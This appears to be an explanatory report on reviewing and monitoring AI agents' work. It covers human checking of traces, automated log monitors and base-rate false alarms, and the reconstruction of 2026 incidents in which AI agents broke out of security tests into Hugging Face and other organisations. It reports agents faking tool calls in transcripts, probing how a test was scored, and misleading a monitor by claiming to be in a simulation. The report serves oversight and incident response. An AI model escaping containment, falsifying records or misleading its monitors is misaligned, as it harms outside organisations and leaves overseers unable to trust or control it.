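Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows how little such a summary should reassure anyone. Suppose 10% of an agent's answers are wrong. Suppose also that the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the chance that the answer is wrong is

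(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.5%

The reader has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the reader compares the discount with the contract, a check that every right answer but only 10% of wrong ones would pass. If the answer passes, the chance that it is wrong falls to 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a check should be hard for a wrong answer to pass.

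People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the controlled study, nine of the twelve participants verified calculations, which have a clear right answer, while some missed errors elsewhere in the same job. Others were reassured by the amount of supporting evidence on the screen. But evidence for the steps an agent took cannot show what it missed, such as a cheaper ticket on a page it never opened. One participant reported being able to check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

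Hiding the process would not solve this, because some participants found real errors by noticing that a step was missing, and those who used the specification display wished they had the context. The process helps readers check for a particular fault in it much more than it helps them judge overall quality.

### How much such small studies can establish

The experiments described here had between 12 and 36 participants, enough to reveal common problems but not to measure them precisely. If the 71 tasks with silent defects had been independent, the 95% interval around the 39% success rate would run from about 29% to 51%. The choice of defects affects the result even more. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the defects in a task about overlapping class times. With a different set of six tasks, the overall rate could have been far higher or lower.

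Small studies also cannot reliably rule out modest improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, a study comparing two separate groups needs about 390 people in each. A study usually needs fewer if each person tries both displays, but twelve is still far too few. The accuracy result of 0.18 therefore makes a large benefit less likely, but does not prove that better displays are useless.

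The participants were mostly technology workers, programmers and students who spent about an hour on short tasks and had some reason to expect a test. None of them had to review a large batch of work, such as 2,000 invoices, on top of other duties. Professional auditors might do better and tired managers might do worse, but the experiments cannot show whether they would.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

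People can instead be involved while the agent works. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built Pista, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains the step, shows the formula and lets the user correct only that step. Sixteen people used both Pista and a version that delivered a finished spreadsheet with a summary.

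Participants understood the work better with Pista. When asked to explain what the agent had done, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points, compared with 2.94 for the ordinary version. But they completed almost the same share of the task, 53% with Pista and 50% without it. They identified an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and the count includes problems that the software pointed out.

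Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as they are made. Their results support this for understanding, but hardly for accuracy. They also count the similarity between Pista's steps and the users' own approach as an advantage. But one participant went ahead because the steps "matched with what I wanted to do", and similar reasoning led people to accept wrong answers from the browser agent. Another trusted Pista more and so checked less thoroughly. Pista also needs somebody at the keyboard, so the manufacturer could not leave the night run unattended if it used Pista throughout.

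Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think about a problem before they accept a machine's answer, for example by having them give their own answer first. Sabouri and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced overreliance, but users preferred less demanding systems, even though they performed worse with them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest trying the method on agents' traces but did not test it. In the accounts department, the software could prompt the manager to use the contract to calculate the discount on a few invoices before it shows the agent's figures.

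Feedback on missed errors may also help. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks addressed the task's requirements and they interpreted the results better, though they were no more likely to run extra checks. Some of the gain could be from practice, because there was no comparison group without feedback. Participants' average confidence hardly changed, so the feedback did not teach them to recognise which of their solutions were wrong.

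Participants' alertness seemed to fade quickly. When a silent defect came directly after a blatant one, they fixed 12 of 24. When a correct solution came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people had the second sequence, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the pattern is real, reviewers of overnight work may miss many errors, because hundreds of correct invoices may separate one error from the next.

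The manufacturer could use this by having a colleague plant a few invoices with known mistakes, such as a discount the contract does not allow, before the manager's morning review. The colleague would block payment on these invoices and afterwards tell her which mistakes she missed. None of these studies tested the method on agents' work, and it would take some of her time. But it would give her regular feedback and an estimate of how many errors of each kind she catches, which she can't get from her own confidence.

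## Using software to read the logs

The accounts manager cannot read 12,000 entries every morning, but software can go through all of them before she arrives. The software has two main weaknesses. When harmful runs are rare, most of its flags are false alarms. A language model reading a log may also accept the agent's explanation of its own actions unless it has other evidence not written by the agent.

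### From the log to a verdict

A typical review pipeline has six steps, and each can miss a different kind of error.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the logs into one format and order | Gaps in the numbering; payments that appear in only one log | Actions that no log recorded |
| Apply fixed rules | A payment above £5,000 without approval; an invoice paid twice | Mistakes that leave every field valid, such as a misread discount clause |
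| Have a model read the run | Permitted actions that together depart from the task; doubts in the agent's reasoning | Facts outside the log; errors that the agent explains convincingly |
| Rank the flags | Which flags look most urgent | Harmful runs that rank too low for anyone to read |
| Pass some flags to a person | Whether somebody had authorised the action | Errors in runs that no earlier step flagged |
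| Record the verdict | Faults and false alarms that keep recurring | Mistakes in the verdicts themselves |

Snowflake, a data company building a detector for dangerous activity by agents, describes a pipeline much like this one. When a session is too long for a model to read at once, its software splits the log between events. A split can separate an instruction from the action that violates it, so the parts overlap slightly and the software combines their results into one verdict per session. Every event keeps its identifier, so a reviewer can trace a flag to the original entry.

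Snowflake's software also treats a crash or a garbled answer from the model as a failed review. If it treated a blank answer as "no problem found", a fault in the reviewing software would clear runs that had not been reviewed.

Fixed rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but most of them test one action or a simple combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company added monitoring of whole runs. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI now wants monitoring to address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. The invoice agent may have permission to update a supplier's bank details and permission to pay that supplier. If it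 does both within a minute because of an emailed request, the email may be part of a common fraud.

At the last step, Snowflake's reviewers must give a reason for each verdict, and nobody can edit it later. The manager could use such a record to find rules that keep flagging harmless payments.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100 runs. Only 9 of the 109 flags are right:

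9 / (9 + 100) = 8%

Harmless runs outnumber harmful ones so heavily that most flags are false alarms even when the software wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless runs. This is called the base-rate problem. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Case | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9 | 100 | 8% |
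| Catches all 10 harmful runs | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 harmful runs instead of 10 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

A detector can be very useful even if only 8% of its flags are correct. A person who reads the 109 flagged runs finds nine of the ten harmful ones, whereas 109 runs chosen at random would probably contain none. But after dozens of false alarms, reviewers may start dismissing flags without reading them, much as Claude Code's users accept permission prompts.

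Snowflake's own figures are in the same range. Its staff reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in the company's internal data. They confirmed 21 (3.4%) and classed 561 as authorised engineering or security work. Another two were candidates, and 26 needed more context. If all 28 proved real, 8% of the flags would have been correct. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, though they are unfavourable to it, and Snowflake says they do not represent accuracy in production.

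The false alarms came mostly from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Neither the technique nor the model's confidence distinguished this work well from real attacks. Reviewers needed to know who had asked for the work and whether that person had the authority to request it, so a company can probably reduce false alarms by giving its detector records of approvals and job roles.

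Snowflake's staff reviewed only flagged sessions, so they cannot tell from their figures how many harmful sessions the detector missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged sessions would not help much. In the example, only one of the 9,891 unflagged runs is harmful, so a sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including it. Planting known faults, as the manufacturer could do for its manager, tests a detector much faster.

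Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector. The one in the example classifies about 99% of runs correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99.9%. Snowflake mentions 98.2% accuracy in its plans for its product, but that figure means little unless we know what share of the test sessions were harmful.

A second filter can make the number of flags manageable. According to the rud.is blog's review (2026) of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company has a second stage that removes false alarms from its monitor's flags and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers. If a second filter in the example removed 90% of the false alarms and one of the nine correct flags, 8 of the remaining 18 flags would be correct. The filter would do worse if the same misleading text fooled both stages, because it would then discard harmful runs along with harmless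 ones.

### The runs that Anthropic's search missed

A monitor can flag only the runs it receives. The same blog reports that roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds went through Anthropic's monitor at some point. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs it receives but receives half of all runs, it catches about 45% of all harmful runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

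Gaps in coverage also affected a search Anthropic made that summer. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

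Anthropic's review of its logs found break-ins that the victims had missed, but Anthropic had held the logs for up to three months and searched them only after another company's disclosure. The break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms.

The search also missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on agents to do the searching so that it could disclose its findings quickly, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. A better detector would not have found the incident, because the search never covered those transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation. It scanned the missing set and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems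 in January. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Filtering first meant Claude didn't have to read the other 98%, but the filter would have missed any harmful run without recognisable signs of internet access. Finding the four known incidents again is only modest reassurance, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

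The manufacturer can take an equivalent precaution by counting the runs before reviewing them. If the scheduler started 212 night runs and the review covered 209, somebody should look for the other three before anyone reports finding no problems.

### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its regular offline monitor, which reads runs after they finish, would have flagged the first three incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When the monitor could read this reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and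 results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning from every run, however, could cause the monitor to miss harmful ones. In another incident, an internal research model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had attacked a real system. The monitor would have flagged that run, but Anthropic found that it probably would not have flagged it without that statement, because the actions alone did not make the harm clear.

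One way to handle both cases is to run the monitor twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and flag a run if either pass raises an alarm. This would take more computing and produce more false alarms. Anthropic has not announced this design, but it says it will make the monitor more robust to biased reasoning. It has also added a second monitor with instructions aimed at incidents like these. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often an agent's reasoning misleads a monitor, but the result fits the earlier finding that a language model accepted many claims in agents' reports that researchers rejected.

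The invoice agent could mislead a reviewing model in the same way. It wrote that a payment "matches the order after the 2% early-payment discount", which seems correct unless the model also reads the contract.

### Detectors that count the wrong thing

Fixed rules can't be persuaded, but a rule may not measure what its name suggests. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong answer 15% of the time. One of their detectors, meant to show whether a model had verified a result, looked for a repeat of the same calculation.

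In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the result to 6 without comment. The detector recorded no verification. Depending on the model, models silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the calculator errors whose effect the researchers could trace.

One of the researchers then compared the detector's labels with their own reading of 81 runs. The two agreed on 67 runs (83%), but Cohen's kappa was only 0.29. The researcher had found real verification in only six runs, so a program that labeled every run "not verified" would have agreed with the researcher on 75 (93%). The detector identified four of the six and wrongly labeled another 12 runs as verified, so only a quarter of its positive labels were right. All 12 false positives arose because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when a model was stuck in a loop.

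Three other detectors agreed with the researcher completely, but the review favoured agreement because the researcher could see the automatic labels and, for most runs, confirmed all of them in one step. Two other people labelled a random sample without seeing the automatic labels. On verification, they agreed with each other no better than the detector had agreed with the researcher, with a kappa of 0.29. Part of the difficulty is therefore that people do not reliably recognise verification in a trace, which limits how well any detector can agree with them.

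The manufacturer could make the same mistake with a rule that marks an invoice "checked against contract" whenever the agent opens the contract file. A better rule would require a log entry with the contract's discount, the discount the agent applied and whether the two matched.

### What a weaker model can check

Having the strongest available model read every run is expensive, so companies would like a cheaper one to do it. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues tested six older or smaller models as reviewers of code written by stronger agents. Their main set contained 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems in open-source projects. The projects' official tests showed that 101 had failed, 76 of them because something was missing. In one case, the agent had to make a program reject every value except true and false. The agent's code looked right, but Python treats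 the number 1 as equal to true, so the program still accepted 1.

Each reviewer could accept an attempt, reject it or answer "uncertain". None of the six models did best when given the full trace, and one caught only 17% of the omissions that way. Guo and colleagues also tried giving reviewers organised but unchecked notes listing the requirements and possible gaps. Finally, they gave reviewers the results of the official tests. The table compares the last two methods on 122 attempts that the researchers had set aside while choosing how to present the evidence.

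| Reviewer | Defects caught, notes | Good work rejected, notes | Defects caught, test results | Good work rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32 billion) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72 billion) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
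| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When the models had only the notes, their rejections were little help in identifying defective attempts. Of the 122 attempts, 90 (74%) were defective. The defect rate was 76% among the attempts GPT-4.1 rejected and 72% among those the smallest model rejected.

The reviewer's scores were near-perfect when it had test results, but the same tests had determined the right answers, so it mainly had to read a result and repeat it. For this reason, Guo and colleagues present these scores as an upper limit. In a separate set of 61 correct attempts, the smallest model rejected ten because it misread passing tests as failing. Software should therefore act directly on a clear test result instead of having a small model interpret it.

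Guo and colleagues call a question groundable if the reviewer has an independent check that can settle it. In ordinary work nobody has the official tests, so they built a pipeline that tries to produce checks of its own:

1. It rejects an attempt that changed no code.
2. It rejects an attempt that introduced an error which software can find without running the program.
3. It has a model write a new test and keeps the test only if the original code fails it for lack of the requested behaviour. It then runs the test on the changed code, accepting a pass and rejecting a failure.
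4. It sends everything else to the smallest reviewer, which votes five times and may answer "uncertain".

On 121 attempts, the pipeline caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the good work. A third of its decisions were wrong. Rejecting every attempt would have been wrong only 26% of the time, though it would have been useless. The automatic checks decided only 36 cases, and the small model decided the other 85, making 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. The study supports using weaker models when a decisive check exists, but it also shows that current tools can seldom supply one.

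A failed test was much better evidence than a passed one. Rejecting an attempt that failed the new test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time, because a test may cover only part of what the task requires. The same is true of checking invoices. If software recalculates a discount from the contract and gets a different amount, the manager has good reason to hold the payment, but if the amounts match, she still does not know whether the goods arrived.

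### Why running a check helps more than a longer explanation

The same model produces an agent's explanations and its mistakes, so a longer explanation from the invoice agent would only repeat its misreading of "early payment" in more detail. Checking an agent's work means comparing it with something the agent did not write, such as the contract's terms or how a program behaves when it runs.

However, the check has to go beyond the agent's own sources. Adeniji and colleagues repeated their experiment with chemistry questions that required five models to look up the energies of molecules in a database. When a lookup returned a wrong value, the models used it in 681 of the 702 traceable cases, and they repeated a faulty lookup only twice in 718 cases. If the first lookup was wrong, between 2% and 4% of the final answers were right. Recalculating the arithmetic in such a run would reveal no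 mistake, so a reviewer would have to compare the value with the database to find the error.

After a check shows that a result is wrong, somebody still has to find the step that caused it, which may be far from where the damage appears. The misread clause, for example, was far from most of the 640 wrong payments. Language models do not seem to find such steps reliably by reading the logs. Adeniji and colleagues cite REFLECT, a 2026 study that made controlled changes to agents' traces and found that model judges often failed to detect specific faults.

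Repeating the recorded steps is more dependable where it is possible. Software reruns each lookup and calculation in order and stops at the first result that differs from the log. Adeniji and colleagues replayed every tool call in 10,881 runs and reproduced all of them, which confirmed that the errors they had planted were where they intended. But they had designed those errors to be repeatable. In a live accounting system, someone may have changed an order since the run, so the software would need the data as it was then. The software must also never repeat a payment or an email.

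Replaying would reveal a wrong calculation or a corrupted lookup, but not the misread clause, because the agent's arithmetic was correct for the rule it had adopted. To find the misreading, the manufacturer would have to enter each contract's discount terms in a table once and have software calculate the expected amount for every invoice. The manager could then look up the first payment that differed from the expected amount and find the entry where the agent applied the wrong rule.

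## Reconstructing an incident and notifying those affected

A manager can trace an agent's mistake in the company's own records if it stays inside the company, but when the agent has acted on someone else's systems, each side holds only part of the record. Investigators then have to combine the parts, and the company has to tell people outside it what happened.

### Six steps and how they fail

| Step | What investigators do | How it can fail |
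|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | Copy both sides' logs and the agent's files before anyone starts repairs | Nobody recorded the events, or a repair has erased them |
| Align clocks and identities | Measure the difference between the clocks; match each agent to the accounts it used | Entries lack times, or many agents share one account |
| Join the logs | Pair each request in the agent's log with its effect in the other system's log | The logs share no reference number, or one side won't release its log |
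| Order the events | Put all entries into one sequence | Clock errors reverse cause and effect |
| Establish the scope | Search other systems and dates for similar activity | The search covers only the places people thought of |
| Notify | Tell everyone affected what happened and what remains unknown | The company waits for certainty, or can't tell whom to contact |

Clock errors are easy to overlook. Suppose the bank tells the manufacturer that somebody changed supplier 0482's account details overnight. According to the scaffold's log, the invoice agent read an email at 03:15:30 that requested the change. The bank's log records the change at 03:17:10, so the agent seems to have obeyed the email. But if the bank's clock was more than 100 seconds ahead of the scaffold's, the change happened before the agent read the email.

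The investigators can test this with the payment for invoice 1,317, which appears in both logs under the same reference number. The scaffold sent the request at t₀ = 03:16:04.210 and received the answer at t₁ = 03:16:04.655, so the bank must have handled it between those times. If the bank's log gives the time as b = 03:18:34.430, the bank's clock is ahead by about

b − (t₀ + t₁) / 2 = 150.0 seconds

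The error is at most (t₁ − t₀) / 2, or 0.22 seconds. The change therefore took place at 03:14:40 by the scaffold's clock, 50 seconds before the agent read the email. So the email did not prompt the change, and the investigators need to look for another cause.

A logging fault that begins months before an incident can leave investigators with no entries to preserve. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and omitted a setting that one of them needed to publish audit logs for business customers. According to OpenAI (2026), the affected events disappeared, a second fault disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alert for a drop in the number of events. The company opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem.

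### When each company knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face tested all of these steps. The agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running internally. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research environment. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
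| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software server. It takes the server offline and preserves its storage. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face shuts them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
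| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC leads OpenAI to start stopping the test at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first notice. |

OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion nine days after their first confirmed access to data inside Hugging Face's systems. Later activity in OpenAI's own systems, not the Hugging Face intrusion, triggered the alert on 19 July. Without that activity, detection might have taken much longer. OpenAI had investigated related activity twice before the intrusion, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another. The company accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

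The two companies joined their records almost by accident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. These shared identifiers linked the two companies' records, as the bank's reference number did in the invoice example.

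Before that exchange, Hugging Face could describe what the intruder had done but could not identify it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and states that the model behind it was unknown. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this the victim's view, which OpenAI completed five days later. An affected organisation may therefore have to notify its customers before it can identify the agent's owner.

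### What the 17,600 actions include

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the period between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). News reports often give 17,600 actions as the size of the intrusion, but the number covers only the actions Hugging Face recovered from that period.

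Most of the evidence came from a computer that belonged to neither company and that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, then matched the recorded actions with its own platform's logs. If the agents or the computer's operator had first erased the logs on that computer, Hugging Face would have had to rely on what its own systems had recorded.

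The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) add up to 17,613.

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The first two days account for 4,914 actions, 28% of the total, and precede the first access to Hugging Face's production systems in OpenAI's timeline, so the total includes the preparation as well as the intrusion. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* wrongly describes an agent that spent two and a half days in the company's system before carrying out more than 17,600 hacking actions. It also counts two agents, apparently because two models were involved, although hundreds of agents took part.

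The count of 17,600 actions is better read as a minimum for the whole campaign, because it includes only those that Hugging Face could recover. Agents that used other routes may have left no trace in those logs.

OpenAI also dates the agents' first commands on the outside computer to 08:30 UTC on 9 July, six hours after the first action Hugging Face recovered. Hugging Face may have counted earlier requests to the computer that did not run commands, since its total includes submissions to a test hosted there. A clock error could also explain the gap. The cause can't be determined from the published totals, only by comparing the original log entries.

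A person spending ten seconds on each action would need 49 hours to read 17,600 of them, and the agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face used language models to decode and sort them, and reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The manufacturer should test in advance whether its reviewing software will process logs that contain attack commands.

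### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

Their main evidence was a copy of the server folder that the agents had used as a message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the models' reasoning. The folder held about 20 million files and directories. Around 1.2 million had names starting with the letters the agents used to mark messages, but most of these were fragments of larger files. Once reassembled, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading those at ten seconds each would take one person nearly five working weeks.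 Many of the transcripts were also millions of words or word fragments long.

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. Because the investigators estimated these times, their hour-by-hour account of the intrusion is approximate. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

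To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they could see only a little over 90% of the activity. The first figure is somewhat uncertain because, even if they had traced all 100 sampled messages, as many as 3% of all messages on the board could still have come from agents outside the set.

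The investigators also could not be sure that the records were accurate. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the successful fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators found no successful deletion of messages but could not rule it out, because OpenAI copied the folder on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster running the server. A copy held by an outside witness would have removed much of this doubt.

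The investigators could still establish facts that Hugging Face's records did not contain, including that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the intrusion. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents aimed to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues used the agents' reasoning and messages to conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Hundreds of agents had written to one another about what they needed, which is stronger evidence of a motive than one agent's explanation of its own behavior.

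The investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They acknowledge that it could have misled them without their noticing.

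OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July onwards, and Fortune (2026) gave 7 July as the start. The terms excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the investigators could not examine why staff had let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

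METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would help explain why the agents behaved as they did. Investigators would also need a company's internal alerts and messages to explain why it was slow to react.

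### How the scope kept growing

The first notice of an incident is likely to understate its scope. Nine days after OpenAI's first notice of the Hugging Face intrusion, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other public services. OpenAI added that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

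In September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced activity on a German wiki, DseWiki, to OpenAI's agents. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the agents' pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down, which would mean that OpenAI knew of the problem but apparently chose not to disclose it. A visitor log can support the first part of this inference, but it can't show what the visitors understood or whether they told their managers.

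After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began a wider search of about 50 petabytes of data. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* says the company is looking for activity on external systems that nobody had explicitly requested. Software reading ten gigabytes a second would need 58 days to go through the data once, and OpenAI expects the review to take months.

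OpenAI disclosed on 1 October that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its AI agents, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) adds that the count covers notices sent by 26 September. The count includes cases that OpenAI describes as models using internet access in unintended ways, or working without restrictions that it now thinks they should have had, so it is not a count of break-ins. The number may rise as the review continues. Anthropic's transcript search missed an incident because it left out a set of records, and a search of 50 petabytes offers many more opportunities for that mistake.

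The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how long notice can take. The reported access took place on 18 June. OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew, but another 10 to 40 days passed before the government learned of it, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. A company may need some of that time to confirm what happened. Until the affected organisation is told, it can't look for damage, and its own logs may expire.

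The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found agents behaving in unsanctioned ways during its own security tests and contained the activity within an hour. Investigators had far less to reconstruct than the four and a half days of records in the Hugging Face case if that hour began with the agents' first unsanctioned action, but the agents may have been active for longer if it began with an alert. An incident report should give the times of both the first unsanctioned action and the alert, because a fast response can follow a long detection delay.

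### Who has to be told by law

AI laws could require the company that develops a model or system to give notice of such incidents, and data-breach laws could require the same of the organisation that holds the personal data.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, with the high-risk rules in December 2027 or August 2028 |
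| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
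| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| EU's GDPR | Organisation in control of personal data to the data protection authority, and to the people concerned if the risk to them is high | 72 hours after becoming aware for the authority; without undue delay for individuals | 25 May 2018 |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Organisation holding personal data to the information commissioner and the people affected | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | 22 February 2018 |

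The New York date comes from amendments that lawmakers made in early 2026, described in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The amended act largely follows California's definitions.

Most of these deadlines begin when an organisation discovers the incident, so they don't limit how long detection takes. The date of discovery can also be disputed. If SB 53 had covered the agents' activity, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July if discovery meant finding that agents controlled an internal server, which OpenAI staff did on 5 July. It would have fallen on 4 August if discovery meant connecting the agents with Hugging Face. The second interpretation gives a company more time to report if it investigates slowly.

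### Incidents outside the rules

SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

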